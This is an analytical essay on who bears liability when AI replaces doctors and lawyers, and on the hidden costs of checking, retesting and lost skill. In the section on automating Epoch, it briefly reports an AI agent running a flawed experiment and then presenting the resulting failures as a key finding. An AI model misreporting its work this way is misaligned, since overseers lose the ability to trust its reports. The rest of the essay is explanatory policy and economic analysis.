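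In practice, when a system fails, people often blame the person working most closely with it, even if that person could barely control it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. They received much of the blame.

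A doctor who approves an AI system's decisions could end up in the same position. A clinic that asks one doctor to approve 240 decisions in an eight-hour day allows two minutes for each. If a decision is wrong, the doctor's signature is on it, even though the clinic set the pace and another company built the system.

### Sanctions on lawyers

When lawyers have filed fabricated citations, courts have held the lawyers responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 because lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Under the federal rules, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims, no matter who or what drafted it.

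Some judges now think fines are too weak. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, which can discipline them. Only one had used ChatGPT, but the other two had let the filings go out under their names without checking the citations.

These lawyers had plenty of control, so they were not in a moral crumple zone. Anyone with access to a legal database can check in a few minutes whether a case exists. Blaming the lawyer alone is less fair when the error takes hours to find, such as the omission of a controlling precedent. If a firm gives a junior lawyer 30 minutes to check a long brief, the firm deserves much of the blame for what the lawyer misses.

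A sanction also does little for the client. The fine in *Mata* went to the court, and a client who loses a case because of a bad brief has to bring a separate malpractice claim to get any money.

### Who pays

Suppose an AI system misses a tumor on a scan, a hospital doctor approves the result, and the delay costs the patient $300,000. The patient could try several legal routes.

| Legal route | What the patient has to show | Who pays |
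|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the supervising professional | The doctor approved a result that a reasonable doctor would have questioned | The doctor, usually through an insurer |
| Liability of the deploying organization | The hospital chose or monitored the system carelessly, or is answerable for its doctor's negligence | The hospital |
| Product liability | The system was defective and the defect caused the harm | The manufacturer |
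| Joint liability | One or more of them is liable, or, under the broadest proposals, the system's use caused the harm | Any of them, who can then divide the bill |

If the system is autonomous, no doctor approves the result, so the patient has to rely on a claim against the hospital or the manufacturer.

When a doctor is involved, patients have reason to sue the doctor even if the software was at fault. Showing that a complicated program was defective takes expensive technical evidence, while lawyers and courts already know how to handle claims against doctors. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product-liability cases in 25 European countries between 2000 and 2016.

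An American case about a surgical robot shows how hard it can be to supply the technical evidence. According to *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022), the trial court refused to hear a physician with experience in robotic surgery because he didn't know enough about how that robot worked, and the patient lost.

American manufacturers may also argue in their defense that they warned the doctor, who was supposed to use independent judgment. In 1985 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected this defense from a maker of birth-control pills, because doctors played a "relatively passive role" in prescribing them. Zach Harned and colleagues have suggested that a doctor who merely passes on an AI system's diagnosis is just as passive. If courts agree, a manufacturer can't avoid liability by having a doctor sign whatever its system produces.

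*Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* proposes treating the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer as one enterprise that is liable even if none of them was careless. The patient could then collect the $300,000 without first working out whose fault it was, but a careful doctor could have to pay for a flaw that no doctor could have noticed. A sensible version would divide the bill according to how much control each party had, so the manufacturer and the hospital would usually pay most of it.

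### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, explicitly defines software as a product. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the market or into service from December 9, 2026. Someone injured by an AI system will have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

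The directive makes it easier to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court will presume the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

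Two other rules weaken the moral crumple zone. Another person's mistake doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the patient, so the patient in the example could claim the full $300,000 from the manufacturer even if the doctor should have spotted the tumor. A company also can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. A hospital that develops an AI system for its own use counts as the manufacturer, so hospitals can be liable under these rules too.

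The hardest question will be what counts as a defect. Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose an AI system misses 2% of tumors and radiologists miss 5%. A court that expects perfection would find a defect whenever the system missed a tumor, while one that compares the system with radiologists might find none. The directive doesn't settle which standard to use, although it establishes that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

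Wei and colleagues think a manufacturer could argue that software which misses a lesion performs badly but isn't unsafe. That argument looks weak for cancer-detection software, because courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm has failed to do so.

The directive offers little to victims of bad legal advice. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and the loss of private data, as well as the resulting costs. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it doesn't cover other financial losses. A tenant who loses a €20,000 claim because an AI system gave the wrong deadline would have to sue under contract or negligence law instead.

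Member states have to write the directive into their own laws, and some are late. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, 2026. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria had finished consulting on a draft, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4. In September, Baird (2026) listed France and Ireland among the countries that had not published a draft. Until a country passes its law, patients there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

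The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Center-right members replied that the EU already has enough regulation.

### Doctronic's contract

By the time Utah's prescription pilot became public in January 2026, Doctronic had bought a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI. According to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026), company officials said the policy was meant to hold the system to a standard comparable to a human clinician's.

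The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found, however, that Doctronic used its public terms of service to assert that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", deny that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and disclaim liability for harm from delayed care. The terms also capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. A patient who paid $4 for a renewal every month would pay $24 in six months, so their cap would be $200.

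The cap could make the insurance almost worthless to patients, because a liability policy normally pays only what the insured company owes. If a court upheld the cap, a patient who had a stroke after a wrong renewal would get $200, however high the policy's limit was. American courts often refuse to enforce such caps in medical care, but a patient who reads the terms may never ask a lawyer.

In May 2026, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause, withdrawing the denial that AI renewals create a doctor–patient relationship, and lifting the cap for claims that arise from those renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the kind of clinical judgment for which doctors can be sued. The changes matter most in the later phases of the pilot, when the AI works alone and Doctronic may be the only party an injured patient can sue. In the earlier phases, the patient can also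 sue the physician who reviews each renewal.

### Liability that is too weak or too strong

A firm that pays for all the harm its errors cause gains financially from replacing professionals only when this lowers the total cost, including the harm. If it pays less or more than the harm its AI errors cause, it may make the wrong choice. In the earlier hypothetical example, a professional charges $200 and errs in 5% of cases, while an AI system costs $5 and errs in 8%.

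| Loss per error | What the firm pays per AI error | Cost to the firm, professional | Cost to the firm, AI | Firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $700 | $805 | Professional |
| $10,000 | $200, because of a cap | $700 | $21 | AI |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $300 | $165 | AI |
| $2,000 | $6,000, because of triple damages | $300 | $485 | Professional |

Under the $200 cap, the firm uses the AI, which raises the total cost of each case, including patients' losses, by $105. Under triple damages, the firm keeps the professional even though the AI would save $135 per case.

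Treating AI and professionals equally isn't enough to prevent this. Few errors lead to a claim, so the AI can be cheaper for the firm even when the professional is better overall, as the earlier estimate based on malpractice payouts suggested. Negligence law has a similar weakness, because a company that took reasonable care pays nothing for its remaining errors.

Organizations can also be too afraid of liability. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) warns that alarming legal advice can make health care organizations reluctant to try new tools. It also notes that older decision-support software offered opportunities to prevent errors and malpractice claims.

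Liability affects a doctor's individual decisions too. In a simple model by Wei and colleagues, a doctor who wrongly overrules an AI system bears the whole loss, but one who wrongly agrees with it may share the loss with the manufacturer. Suppose the loss is $100,000, a doctor who wrongly agrees bears half of it, and the doctor thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI is right. Overruling the AI has an expected cost to the doctor of $40,000 (40% of $100,000), and agreeing has an expected cost of $30,000 (60% of $50,000), so the doctor has a financial reason to agree even though they think the AI is probably wrong.

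With an equal split, agreeing with the AI is safer for the doctor whenever the AI has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If the doctor bore the whole loss either way, the threshold would be one in two, which is also best for the patient when both kinds of mistake do equal harm. Insurance and concern for patients probably reduce this effect in practice. Wei and colleagues think that AI systems should explain their answers, so that doctors can assess them properly and don't have to follow them to protect themselves.

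### Could malpractice law push doctors out?

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) predicted that malpractice law would eventually drive doctors out of diagnosis. It argued that once an AI system was demonstrably better than doctors, courts would treat using it as part of reasonable care, and hospitals that relied on doctors instead would lose lawsuits. A doctor who overrode the system would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk". Hospitals would then have little reason to pay doctors to make diagnoses, because doctors could not safely disagree with the system.

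Froomkin and colleagues worry about the long-term effects of relying on AI, even when it diagnoses better than doctors. If nearly all medical records come from decisions made by AI, and the AI consistently misdiagnoses one set of symptoms, there may be no cases in which anyone tried a different diagnosis. Neither the system nor an outside observer would necessarily detect the mistake. Training fewer doctors would also leave fewer experts to produce the data needed for better systems.

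How quickly this happens could depend on how courts define reasonable care. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* cites a study that found about half of American states had adopted a "reasonable physician" standard by 2009. Where courts rely more on what doctors customarily do, a doctor who ignores a better AI system is fairly safe from liability until most colleagues use it.

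Froomkin and colleagues propose changing the standard of care to require meaningful physician participation. They admit this would be expensive, because hospitals would pay for the AI without saving on doctors. It could also harm today's patients if doctors' corrections make the AI's answers worse. A hospital could get much of the benefit more cheaply by sending a random 5% of cases to doctors who don't see the AI's answer. Those cases would supply independent diagnoses and keep some doctors in practice. Froomkin and colleagues also consider a control group as a possible solution.

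### Licensing an AI system

Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel disagree about whether doctors should keep the work but agree on how to regulate AI that works without doctors. They and Alon Bergman of the University of Pennsylvania proposed a licensing system for such AI in JAMA on April 29, 2026. Bergman explained the details to Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute.

An AI system would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then work under supervision in a clinic, as a new doctor does in residency, while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence for a limited set of tasks in that setting. It might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would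 last one or two years, with continued monitoring. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would run the licensing, and the office's decisions would bind the states.

The exams are the weakest part, because a model's scores are a poor guide to how safe its advice is. The supervised period is a much better test if it is long enough. A system that makes a serious error with one patient in 500 still has about a 37% chance of making none in its first 500 cases.

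The proposal also gives "real responsibility" to the organization that deploys the system. Bergman wants hospitals to test each system on their own patients, report harmful events and have a clear way to pass difficult cases to a person. This puts the duty on people who can change how the system works in practice, which a doctor with two minutes to approve its answer cannot do.

A company that lost its licence would lose income from every clinic that used its system, so it has a strong reason to be careful. But the threat of losing a licence is only credible if someone else can do the work. Regulators might hesitate to suspend a system if thousands of patients depended on it and their clinics no longer had doctors.

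GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that AI health companies are lobbying for national licensing so that they don't have to follow different rules in each state. Congress has not created such a system, though Penn LDI reports that at least one bill would license AI to prescribe medicines.

Other groups want the states to issue the licences. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from an organization of mostly conservative state legislators, would recognize autonomous clinical AI as a new class of health care provider and distinguish its services from medical devices. The Cicero Institute's similar *AI Clinical Services Act* (August 2026) adds that states must not use regulation to protect the incomes of human professionals. Calling AI care a service could make it harder for patients to get compensation, because product liability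 may not apply to services and patients might then have to prove negligence. A state that adopts either bill could avoid this by making the provider liable for defects, as a manufacturer would be.

### Compensation and blame

People who have been harmed need money to cover treatment and lost income. Many also want somebody to admit what went wrong and face consequences. Courts often deal with both in the same lawsuit, but a country can separate them. Since 1974, a public scheme in New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries, including many caused by medical treatment, whether or not anyone was at fault. In return, patients generally can't sue for compensation. A separate commissioner investigates complaints about doctors.

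A similar scheme could work well for AI errors, because patients wouldn't have to prove that a program was defective or find out who controlled it. A levy on each AI decision could pay for it. If 2% of decisions caused losses averaging $1,000, the levy would have to be $20 plus the cost of running the scheme. The EU directive already allows countries to use compensation schemes for people who can't recover their losses because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

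Private insurance can also pay compensation, up to a limit. A policy that pays at most $10 million a year would cover 20 patients who each lose $100,000. But if one fault in the AI harms 500 such patients, they will get 20 cents for each dollar lost unless the company can pay the rest. Regulators should therefore base the required coverage on how many people one fault could harm before anyone stops the system, as well as on the system's average error rate.

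Insurers can encourage care by charging more to cover systems with worse records, but they can't take the blame. An insurer can pay a negligent doctor's damages, but it can't lose the doctor's licence or apologize on the doctor's behalf. When an AI system is wrong, people should be blamed for the decisions they controlled, such as launching it without proper tests, giving reviewers too little time or ignoring reports of harm. A hospital can make this easier if, before the launch, it names an executive who has the power to stop the system and must answer for leaving it on.

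## Costs that the price of the system leaves out

A company that has to pay for its AI system's mistakes has a reason to count them, but it can more easily overlook other consequences of replacing professionals, because they come later or fall on somebody else. Staff have to check the system's work and keep retesting the system, and over the years fewer people may be able to do the work without it.

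### From 474 times cheaper to 1.18 times

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, has one of the most detailed comparisons of price. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work. Across 220 of these tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes per task, which cost $361 per task at the median wage for the occupation. OpenAI's GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, at about 76 cents per task.

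But these figures cover only the production of an answer, good or bad. Other experts compared the results without knowing which was which, and preferred GPT-5's work to the human's 39% of the time. Suppose an expert reviews everything GPT-5 produces, at an average cost of $86, and does the task from scratch in the other 61% of cases. The expected cost is then

$$\$0.76 + \$86 + 0.61 \times \$361 \approx \$307$$

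which is only 1.18 times cheaper than using the expert from the start.

| Model | Preferred to the expert | Times cheaper, price alone | Times cheaper, with one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 |

The model with the lowest price was the most expensive to use, and it cost more than using no AI. Even a perfect model would cost about $87 per task including review, so it could never cost much less than a quarter of what the expert does. An employer who wants larger savings has to review less.

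Several omissions make GPT-5 look better than it would in an office. The calculation excludes the cost of catastrophic mistakes, although experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic. The tasks came with full instructions and didn't require private data, conversations with colleagues or much unwritten knowledge. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the task required.

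Other choices in the calculation make AI look worse. Losing answers were most often judged acceptable but weaker than the expert's, so an employer might have used many of the answers that the calculation discards. An expert may also need less time to fix a flawed draft than to start again. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses the same 220 tasks, also provides a better measure of what assisted work costs, because it records all the time that experts working with AI spent on setup, instructions, waiting, review and correction.

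### Whole projects

GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models can do far more. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as architecture, game development and data analysis, which had taken people an average of 28.9 hours. An agent succeeded if evaluators thought a reasonable client would accept its work as no worse than the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

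That is a large improvement in 13 months, but a client still has to find out which projects are among the 41%. The average project cost $633. If the AI is as likely to succeed on expensive projects as on cheap ones, trying it first saves an average of $261 in fees, before subtracting the AI's price and the cost of judging its work.

Some failures are easy to spot. Scale AI, which helped create the index, analyzed the early results and found that 35.7% of failed submissions were incomplete or malformed, such as an empty folder. Another 45.6% fell below a professional standard, and a client may need a professional to recognize that. If better models mainly eliminate the incomplete and malformed submissions, the remaining failures will be the ones that cost more to find.

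Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the group's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

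A score of 82% doesn't mean that the model saves 82% of the work, because someone still has to check its output. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment from the previous round in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. Astra allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Only someone who understood the experiment would notice the mistake.

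The test is small, with 11 tasks in the October round, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch removed a chart-making task because an earlier Claude model could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that AI can do also biases the test against AI, because the remaining tasks are the ones it is more likely to fail.

### Why checking can consume the saving

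Lawyers have to check an AI system's work because they have a duty not to mislead the court. Joshua Yuvaraj, a law scholar at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that as AI makes legal work more efficient, the need for manual checking rises correspondingly. Yuvaraj concludes that the net value of AI in legal practice, which is what it saves minus what it costs to verify the results, will often be negligible.

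Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief and an AI system drafts it in a few minutes. Confirming that the 30 cases it cites exist takes one hour, reading them to see whether they support the brief takes five, and looking for important cases it omitted takes three. A lawyer who does all of this saves about one hour. One who only confirms that the cases exist saves about nine, but may file a brief that misstates the law.

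The paradox is much weaker when an answer is easier to check than to find. The public defenders interviewed by Cheong and colleagues saw the most promise in using AI to sort through evidence, such as large volumes of recordings. If an AI system finds a useful minute in 40 hours of phone calls, the lawyer can listen to that minute. Listening to it won't reveal what the system missed, but an overworked lawyer might not have heard any of the 40 hours otherwise.

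Checking can also require tools that cost more than the AI. One of the lawyers in those interviews couldn't afford Westlaw, a leading legal database, and relied on a free one that came with state bar membership.

It is also hard to motivate people to check a reliable system carefully. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which doing so becomes prohibitively expensive as AI gets more reliable. Suppose careful checking takes $5 worth of effort per answer, and the employer can pay checkers only for the errors they find. The payment per error then has to be at least $100 if 5% of answers are wrong, and at least $5,000 if 0.1% are wrong.

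Automating most cases can increase the total work. Canale (2026) argues in *The Last Human Gate* that an organization should count all the hours people spend on exceptions, verification, correction and maintenance, including hours that have moved to another team. For example, an office might handle 1,000 cases a month: 800 simple ones that take 15 minutes each and 200 hard ones that take 90 minutes each, for a total of 500 hours. An AI system that handles all the simple cases automates 80% of the caseload but saves only 200 hours. If the system adds more than 200 hours of verification, correction and maintenance, the total work increases.

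| Work on the 800 simple cases | Hours per month |
|---|---|
| Before: people do them | 200 |
| After: checking each answer for 10 minutes | 133 |
| After: spending an hour on each of 40 corrections | 40 |
| After: maintaining the system | 40 |

The office now spends 213 hours on the simple cases, 13 more than before. If it could safely check only one answer in four, it would spend about 113 hours, 87 fewer than before. So the saving depends more on how much checking the AI's answers need than on how many cases it handles.

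A high success rate on individual steps can also be misleading. Canale tested models on 300 invented business projects that each had to pass a series of reviews. The best model completed 95% of the reviews correctly but got every review right in only 77% of the projects.

### Testing that never finishes

A hospital that tests an AI system learns how one version performed on one group of patients, and it needs to test again when either changes. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alarm because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the alarm was raising spurious alerts (Finlayson et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2021). In law, a system that gave the right filing deadline in June can be wrong in July because the legislature has changed the deadline.

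These tests can be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%, a tester needs about 480 cases with known answers. If a professional charges $200 to supply each answer, one test costs $96,000, and testing four times a year costs $384,000. A service with 100,000 cases a year would then pay $3.84 per case for testing, while one with 5,000 would pay about $77. Small clinics could share the cost, but a shared test might miss a problem that affects only one clinic's patients.

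### Losing skill

Relying on AI may make professionals worse at working without it, an effect called deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterward. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

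That is six fewer patients in every 100, a large drop in a few months. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centers that never introduced AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centers did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may have missed more. Patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas, which would help explain why detection with AI was only 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without it in the first period. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, notes that other researchers have contested the study's causal interpretation and that a correction to the study has been published.

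Researchers could settle the matter by introducing AI at some randomly chosen centers before others, and then testing all the doctors without it.

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. Singh and colleagues cite a study in which programmers who used AI while learning a new software library gained little speed on average and were worse at reading and debugging code without help. In another study, high-school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems, but after losing access they scored below classmates who had never had it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, so how an organization uses AI may matter as much as how often.

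### Fewer juniors now, fewer experts later

Professionals usually learn on simple cases. A junior lawyer reviews documents and drafts routine contracts, which is the work an AI system can most easily take over. The firm loses little at first, because its senior lawyers are still there.

Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts with 30-year careers, so about 33 retire each year. If a third of juniors become experts after eight years, the profession has to hire 100 juniors a year to replace them. If it hires only 50, the number of experts stays the same for eight years and then falls by about 17 a year. Restoring the old rate of hiring takes another eight years to have any effect. If AI can do half of the experts' work by then, the smaller number will be enough, but otherwise the profession will have a shortage that it can't fix quickly.

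Employment data give some reason for concern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. The comparison accounts for problems that affect a whole firm, but not for everything that might hurt junior programmers in particular, such as excessive hiring during the pandemic.

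By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied 11 occupations exposed to AI in Denmark and found essentially no effect on earnings or recorded hours by the end of 2024. Both studies are too early to show how today's much stronger models are affecting junior hiring, and neither can show how many experts there will be in ten years.

### Keeping people who can take over

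An organization that loses its experts also loses its fallback, the people who can do the work when the AI fails, meets an unfamiliar case or is unavailable. Bauer's model estimates how much work people must keep doing to preserve this ability. Let *π* be the AI's failure rate, *φ* the speed at which people learn from failures and *γ* the speed at which unused skill fades. The share of cases in which people must stay actively involved is

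$$h = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma}$$

At this share, the skill people gain from failures, *hφπ*, equals the skill they lose in the cases left to the AI, (1 − *h*)*γ*.

Surprisingly, people must do more when the AI gets better. Bauer calculates that radiologists must stay involved in 92% of cases when the AI's failure rate is 10%. If that rate fell to 1% and nothing else changed, they would have to stay involved in 99% of cases, leaving almost none for the AI to take over.

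This result depends on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. Radiologists surely also learn from ordinary scans if they read them without AI and then find out whether they were right. If each such scan built skill four times as fast as disuse erodes it, reading about one scan in five without AI would be enough to maintain their skill. Hospitals could also have doctors practice on stored cases, as pilots practice engine failures in a simulator. The model gives good reason to doubt that people can keep their skills by approving AI answers, but its 92% is a poor guide to how much unaided work they need.

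Organizations may not be willing to pay for this practice. In the model by Singh and colleagues, keeping a less capable worker involved lowers output today but builds skill that the firm may need later. The worker can take that skill to a competitor, so the firm may invest too little. Competition for staff can help, because people like jobs in which they learn, and a firm that can't offer higher pay can offer better practice. In the model, this competition mostly benefits workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, while the least skilled, who have the most to learn, may get less practice.

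### A bank that changed its mind

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union challenged the cuts at Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank apologized, admitted it had not adequately considered everything relevant, and let the 45 employees keep their jobs.

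The bank's own figure of two thousand calls a week should have raised doubts, because it comes to about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 employees. If an employee can handle 40 calls a day, the bot had replaced the work of about ten people. The calls that still reached staff may also have been longer than average, because a bot is likely to resolve the simple ones.

This case shows how a firm can overestimate the work that a useful system saves, not that the bot performed badly. The mistake was fairly cheap to correct because the bank reversed the decision within weeks, while the employees were still available.

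### Who pays

Besides wages and the price of AI, the substitution model by Banerjee and colleagues includes the cost of developing a system, spread over the number of times the organization uses it. It also includes the risks that the system will be unreliable, break a rule or damage the organization's reputation, weighted by how exposed and sensitive to risk the organization is. Employing people also carries risks, including errors, absence and turnover.

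In the model, once AI becomes the cheapest choice, it remains so as long as its full cost never rises, the cost of people stays the same and switching is nearly free. If a firm reverses its decision to use AI, either one of these conditions failed or the firm misjudged the costs in the first place, as the bank apparently did.

An organization counts harm to other people as a cost only if the harm leads to a penalty or damages its reputation. Cheong and colleagues quote a judge who complained that fabricated citations had "required this court to spend excessive time", at the expense of taxpayers and of litigants who may wait years for a decision. A law firm that saves money by skipping its checks bears little of this harm unless the court punishes it.

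The table extends the earlier hypothetical example, in which each error costs $2,000, with invented figures for the other costs.

| Cost per case | Professional | AI system | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $200 | $5 | Firm |
| Errors | $100 | $160 | Firm, if liable for them all |
| Checking | $10 | $60 | Firm |
| Retesting | $0 | $4 | Firm |
| Time spent by courts and other parties | $10 | $60 | Taxpayers and other parties |
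| Lost training and fallback | $0 | $50 | Future clients and employers |
| **Total for the firm** | **$310** | **$229** | |
| **Total for everyone** | **$320** | **$339** | |

The firm saves $81 per case by switching, but everyone combined, including the firm, loses $19. That loss depends on the last two costs, which are also the hardest to estimate. For example, nobody knows how much it will cost clients in 2036 if a junior lawyer drafts one fewer contract now.

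A regulator or professional body could make firms account for these costs. Courts can charge a careless party for the time it wastes. A profession could require applicants for a licence to complete a minimum number of cases without AI, or charge firms that use AI a training levy. The levy would have some precedent, since public money already supports some professional training, such as American hospital residencies.

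### Replies

Supporters of replacement can reply that some of these costs are temporary. If better models and tools reduced checking from $60 to $20 per case in the table, the AI system's total would fall to $299 and replacement would be better for all parties combined. The speed of improvement on the Remote Labor Index makes this plausible. But better models aren't always cheaper. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that many tasks already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2. The cost of lost training also grows with time, because the shortage of experts appears only years after firms stop hiring juniors.

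Professionals need checking and training too, and a fair comparison has to include those costs. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the cost of reviewing the experts' work. If every expert's answer also needed an $86 review, the expert would cost $447 and the combination of GPT-5 and an expert about $359. The saving would rise from 1.18 times to 1.24 times. Counting these costs makes little difference when people still have to redo most of the AI's work, but it matters more for a system whose answers people usually accept.

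Lost skill also matters less if the AI system is nearly always available. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 32% of patients with AI, while their rate without it falls from 28% to 22%. Patients are better off on average than if doctors had never used AI, as long as it is working for more than 60% of colonoscopies, and most hospital software is available far more often than that. If doctors could keep their skills by working without AI on a tenth of patients, they would find adenomas in about four fewer patients per 1,000 than if they always used it. That might be a reasonable tradeoff for having doctors who can work well when the AI fails, but the patients examined without it could reasonably ask why they were chosen.

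This reply assumes that doctors' results with AI don't get worse as their own skill declines, which may be false if they have to guide the camera well or judge what the AI highlights. It also assumes that the system stays affordable. If a hospital no longer has doctors who can work without the AI, it may have to pay a large price increase that it could otherwise have refused.
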